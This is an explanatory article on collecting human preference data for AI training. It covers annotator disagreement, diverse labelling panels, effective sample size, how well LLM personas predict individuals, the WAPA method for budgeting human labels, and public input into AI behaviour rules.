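Developers often take the majority label for each pair and treat the other labels as mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on the individual labels behind two datasets. Four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and three to five judged each of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about the better answer on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

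They then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

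One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and neither length is an error. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement without asking the annotators, and their classifications agreed only moderately with one another, so the percentages are rough. Even so, errors could explain most of the disagreement only if they were far more common than they appeared.

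Ordinary reward models largely failed to detect these disagreements. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, scored two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed which was better, and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite answers. An AI judge did no better, naming a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed and 74% of those on which they disagreed.

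Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each answer as well as an average. On MultiPref, these models identified strongly divided pairs better than ordinary reward models did, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.40 to 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They picked the preferred answer as accurately as ordinary models, but identifying divided pairs was still difficult.

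A developer who finds a pair of answers that annotators disagree about can leave it out of training or teach the model to ask what the user wants. AI judges may then give the model lower scores for asking. On ambiguous requests, one AI judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked for clarification.

### What broader panels found

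*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early attempt to collect preferences from a wider range of people. It covers 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Participants described themselves and the behaviour they wanted from AI, then rated answers from 21 models, often on controversial subjects. A code links each rating to the participant's profile, so researchers can study who preferred what.

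A varied panel can still produce uninformative labels if the answers are too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had edited three of the answers to express different values, using two scales from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression.

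In every country, people's choices clustered around the middle of both scales but spread widely in all directions. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, all the models leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. The main analysis left out cases where a participant chose the fourth answer, an ordinary one from Llama 3.3 70B, so it may overstate the mismatch.

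This affects training because labellers can choose only from the answers they see. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, on average. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. The researchers also used PRISM's prompts to fine-tune models towards each of the four values. With independently written answers, the trained models beat their starting versions only about half the time. With deliberately varied answers, they won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both labelled the pairs and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from varied answers but did not measure whether people were happier with it.

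The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of human comparisons, 66% of which are in languages other than English. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. Annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

### Why the number of people matters

Labels from one person tend to reflect the same tastes, so 1,000 labels from one annotator reveal less about a population than one label from each of 1,000 people. Survey statisticians estimate the number of independent labels that a dataset is worth as

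total labels / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

where m is the number of labels per person and c is the share of the variation in labels that comes from lasting differences between people. The table assumes that c is 0.1 and that everyone in a dataset gave the same number of labels.

| Dataset | Comparisons | People | Worth in independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 169,352 | 115 | About 1,100 |
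| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | About 10,000 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | About 32,000 |

PRISM has less than a sixth as many comparisons as Anthropic-HH but is worth about nine times as many independent labels. Asking the 115 people behind Anthropic-HH for more labels would barely help, because all their labels together can never be worth more than 115/0.1, or 1,150, independent ones. This calculation applies to questions about a population, such as how much people like long answers. More labels from the same people can still teach a reward model about new subjects.

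### Whether a persona answers like the person

Instead of recruiting more people, a developer could give an AI judge a description of someone and ask it to answer as that person would. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such personas against the people they described in *PRISM-X*. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned, talked with four language models without knowing which was which, and ranked them. GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographic details and what they had said about their values and the AI behaviour they wanted.

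Overall, the personas ranked the four models much as people did. The models' estimated strengths had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the human results. The correlation rests on only four models, two of which people clearly preferred, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than the figure suggests. The personas were much worse at predicting what each person would choose.

| Source of the prediction | Identified the person's favourite of four models |
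|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
| Persona that held its own conversations | 32% |
| Persona that read the person's conversations | 40% |
| The person's own ratings of the four models | 69% |

Position bias explains part of the gap. Personas that held their own conversations ranked the model listed first in their instructions as the best 45% of the time, and the model listed last 7% of the time. Because the researchers randomised the order, this bias mostly cancelled out in the overall ranking, but it still made individual predictions less accurate.

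The personas also varied less than people did. They tended to discuss familiar policy questions such as universal basic income, while people also raised abortion, immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The difference in variety was largest in conversations about emotional wellbeing. A developer who used personas to write prompts as well as label answers would therefore miss part of the target distribution.

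GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues point to newer methods that train a model specifically to imitate people. Their results are strong evidence against using simple persona prompts to predict individuals, but they do not establish how well better simulators could do.

### Deciding whose labels to buy

If personas predict some people better than others, a developer with a limited budget could use AI labels where they work and ask people for the rest. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to divide the budget, called welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA). Asking people only about the pairs the AI most likely mislabeled could leave some people badly represented, so WAPA also takes account of who would benefit from each label.

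The method starts with a small model's estimate, p, of the probability that a given person prefers the first answer in a pair. Three larger models make their own estimates, and m is their average. The expected error in the small model's label is

m × (1 − p)² + (1 − m) × p²

The expected error is 0.49 if p is 0.9 and m is 0.4, but 0.24 if both are 0.6. A human label for the first pair should therefore remove about twice as much error.

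WAPA then adjusts this figure for the person. In the main setting, the priority of a comparison is approximately proportional to

expected error × the person's weight × (quality of the person's labels so far + 0.5)^(−6)

Quality is 1 minus the average squared error of the person's labels. With equal weights and equal expected errors, someone whose labels have a quality of 0.77 gets about 44% more priority than someone at 0.85. A developer can also double the weight of a chosen group, such as the students it designed a tutoring product for. WAPA selects the comparison with the highest priority, updates that person's estimated quality and repeats until the budget runs out. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the best possible total for the estimated objective, but the estimates depend on how well the three larger models represent these people.

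The main experiments used four regional collections of 67 to 77 personas, with more than 600 comparisons each. They obtained true labels for 20% of the comparisons. The table gives label quality for the African collection as a percentage. The favoured group is a random tenth of the personas.

| Labels | Average persona | Worst-represented tenth | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
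| 20% true labels, chosen at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| 20% true labels, WAPA with no priorities | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| 20% true labels, WAPA with both priorities | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Most of the improvement came from finding probable errors. Doubling the favoured group's weight noticeably raised that group's quality, but prioritising badly represented personas had little effect. On its own, prioritising them raised the worst tenth's quality by only 0.1 to 0.3 points across the four collections. Combined with priority for the favoured group, it usually left the worst tenth slightly worse off than with no priorities, because the favoured group used some of the budget.

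Ding and colleagues then used the mixed labels to train a 4-billion-parameter model with DPO and tested how well it predicted preferences on new comparisons. WAPA recovered 75% to 86% of the average gain that true labels on every pair would have brought. A method that sent the small model's most uncertain pairs for labelling recovered 40% to 49%. The choice of whom to favour had almost no effect after training. In the two collections where the researchers varied it, each quality measure changed by no more than 0.13 points for the personas in training.

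These 70-odd personas were invented, and a language model supplied the preferences that the experiment treated as true labels. The results therefore show how efficiently one model's judgments of what the personas would prefer can correct another's. Thirteen human raters also ranked some of the trained models' answers, and on average they placed WAPA's about level with those from full labelling. But they judged whether an answer suited a written profile rather than whether they wanted it themselves.

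The AI labels were poor in a separate test that used survey answers from 3,130 real people in four regions of the United States. The small model's predictions had an average quality of 42% to 44%, while giving equal probability to every option would have scored at least 60%, because the questions had three to five options. Even after WAPA bought 20% of the answers, average quality was at most 60%. Buying a random 20% and treating every option as equally likely for the rest would have given at least 68%. A stronger model might predict these people much better, but the result shows why a developer should check its personas against real members of a group before using them to fill in missing labels. The researchers did not train a model on the survey data.

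### Asking the public about rules

People can help decide the rules that an AI judge applies, instead of labelling more pairs. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained the ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer. Three of the answers expressed different opinions about the best response, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

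A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. The largest differences were on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI then tried two ways to turn the differences into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Model Spec and tested whether the changes brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported the changes. The researcher noticed subtler points, such as that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but automated analysis could handle far more responses. Company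 staff reviewed the proposals, adopted some and deferred or rejected others.

One rule can guide millions of AI labels, so this approach needs relatively little human judgement. A rule can also require a model to ask a question or present several views, which the model can't learn from a comparison if neither answer does so. But OpenAI still had to combine conflicting opinions. It concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. An average agreement of 80% could mean that everyone objected to a fifth of the rankings or that a minority objected to most of them. The company also did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

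### How many people a group needs

A developer needs about 385 randomly chosen people to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, what share of a group prefers one answer. This number is almost the same for a large town as for a country of a billion people, which supports the view that a small, well-chosen sample is enough, but the total grows with the number of groups. Dividing each of five countries by sex and into three age bands gives 30 groups, which require about 11,500 people, more than three times the number who labelled Community Alignment. A developer can therefore have many comparisons but still lack representative human data.

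Shared preferences reduce the need for separate samples. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained one model on everyone's pooled preferences and another that also adapted to each participant. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the untuned one and the personalised model 5.8 points above it. Pooling achieved about three-quarters of the personalised model's gain, although much of the pooled model's advantage came from longer answers. People's wishes were also fairly stable, with 92% agreeing that what they had written about AI behaviour two years earlier still reflected their views.

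These averages don't show whether some groups lost out. The experiment also can't show how much PRISM's diversity contributed, because neither model learned from a narrow panel. To test both, researchers could train three copies of one model: one on labels from a few dozen members of each group, one on labels from several hundred, and one on labels from personas of those members. Other people from the same groups would then compare the models, and the researchers would report each group's results separately. Until then, a developer can use personas for bulk labelling and estimate their bias with the correction described earlier. The correction needs a random human sample from every group, since a persona may be accurate for one group and badly wrong for another.
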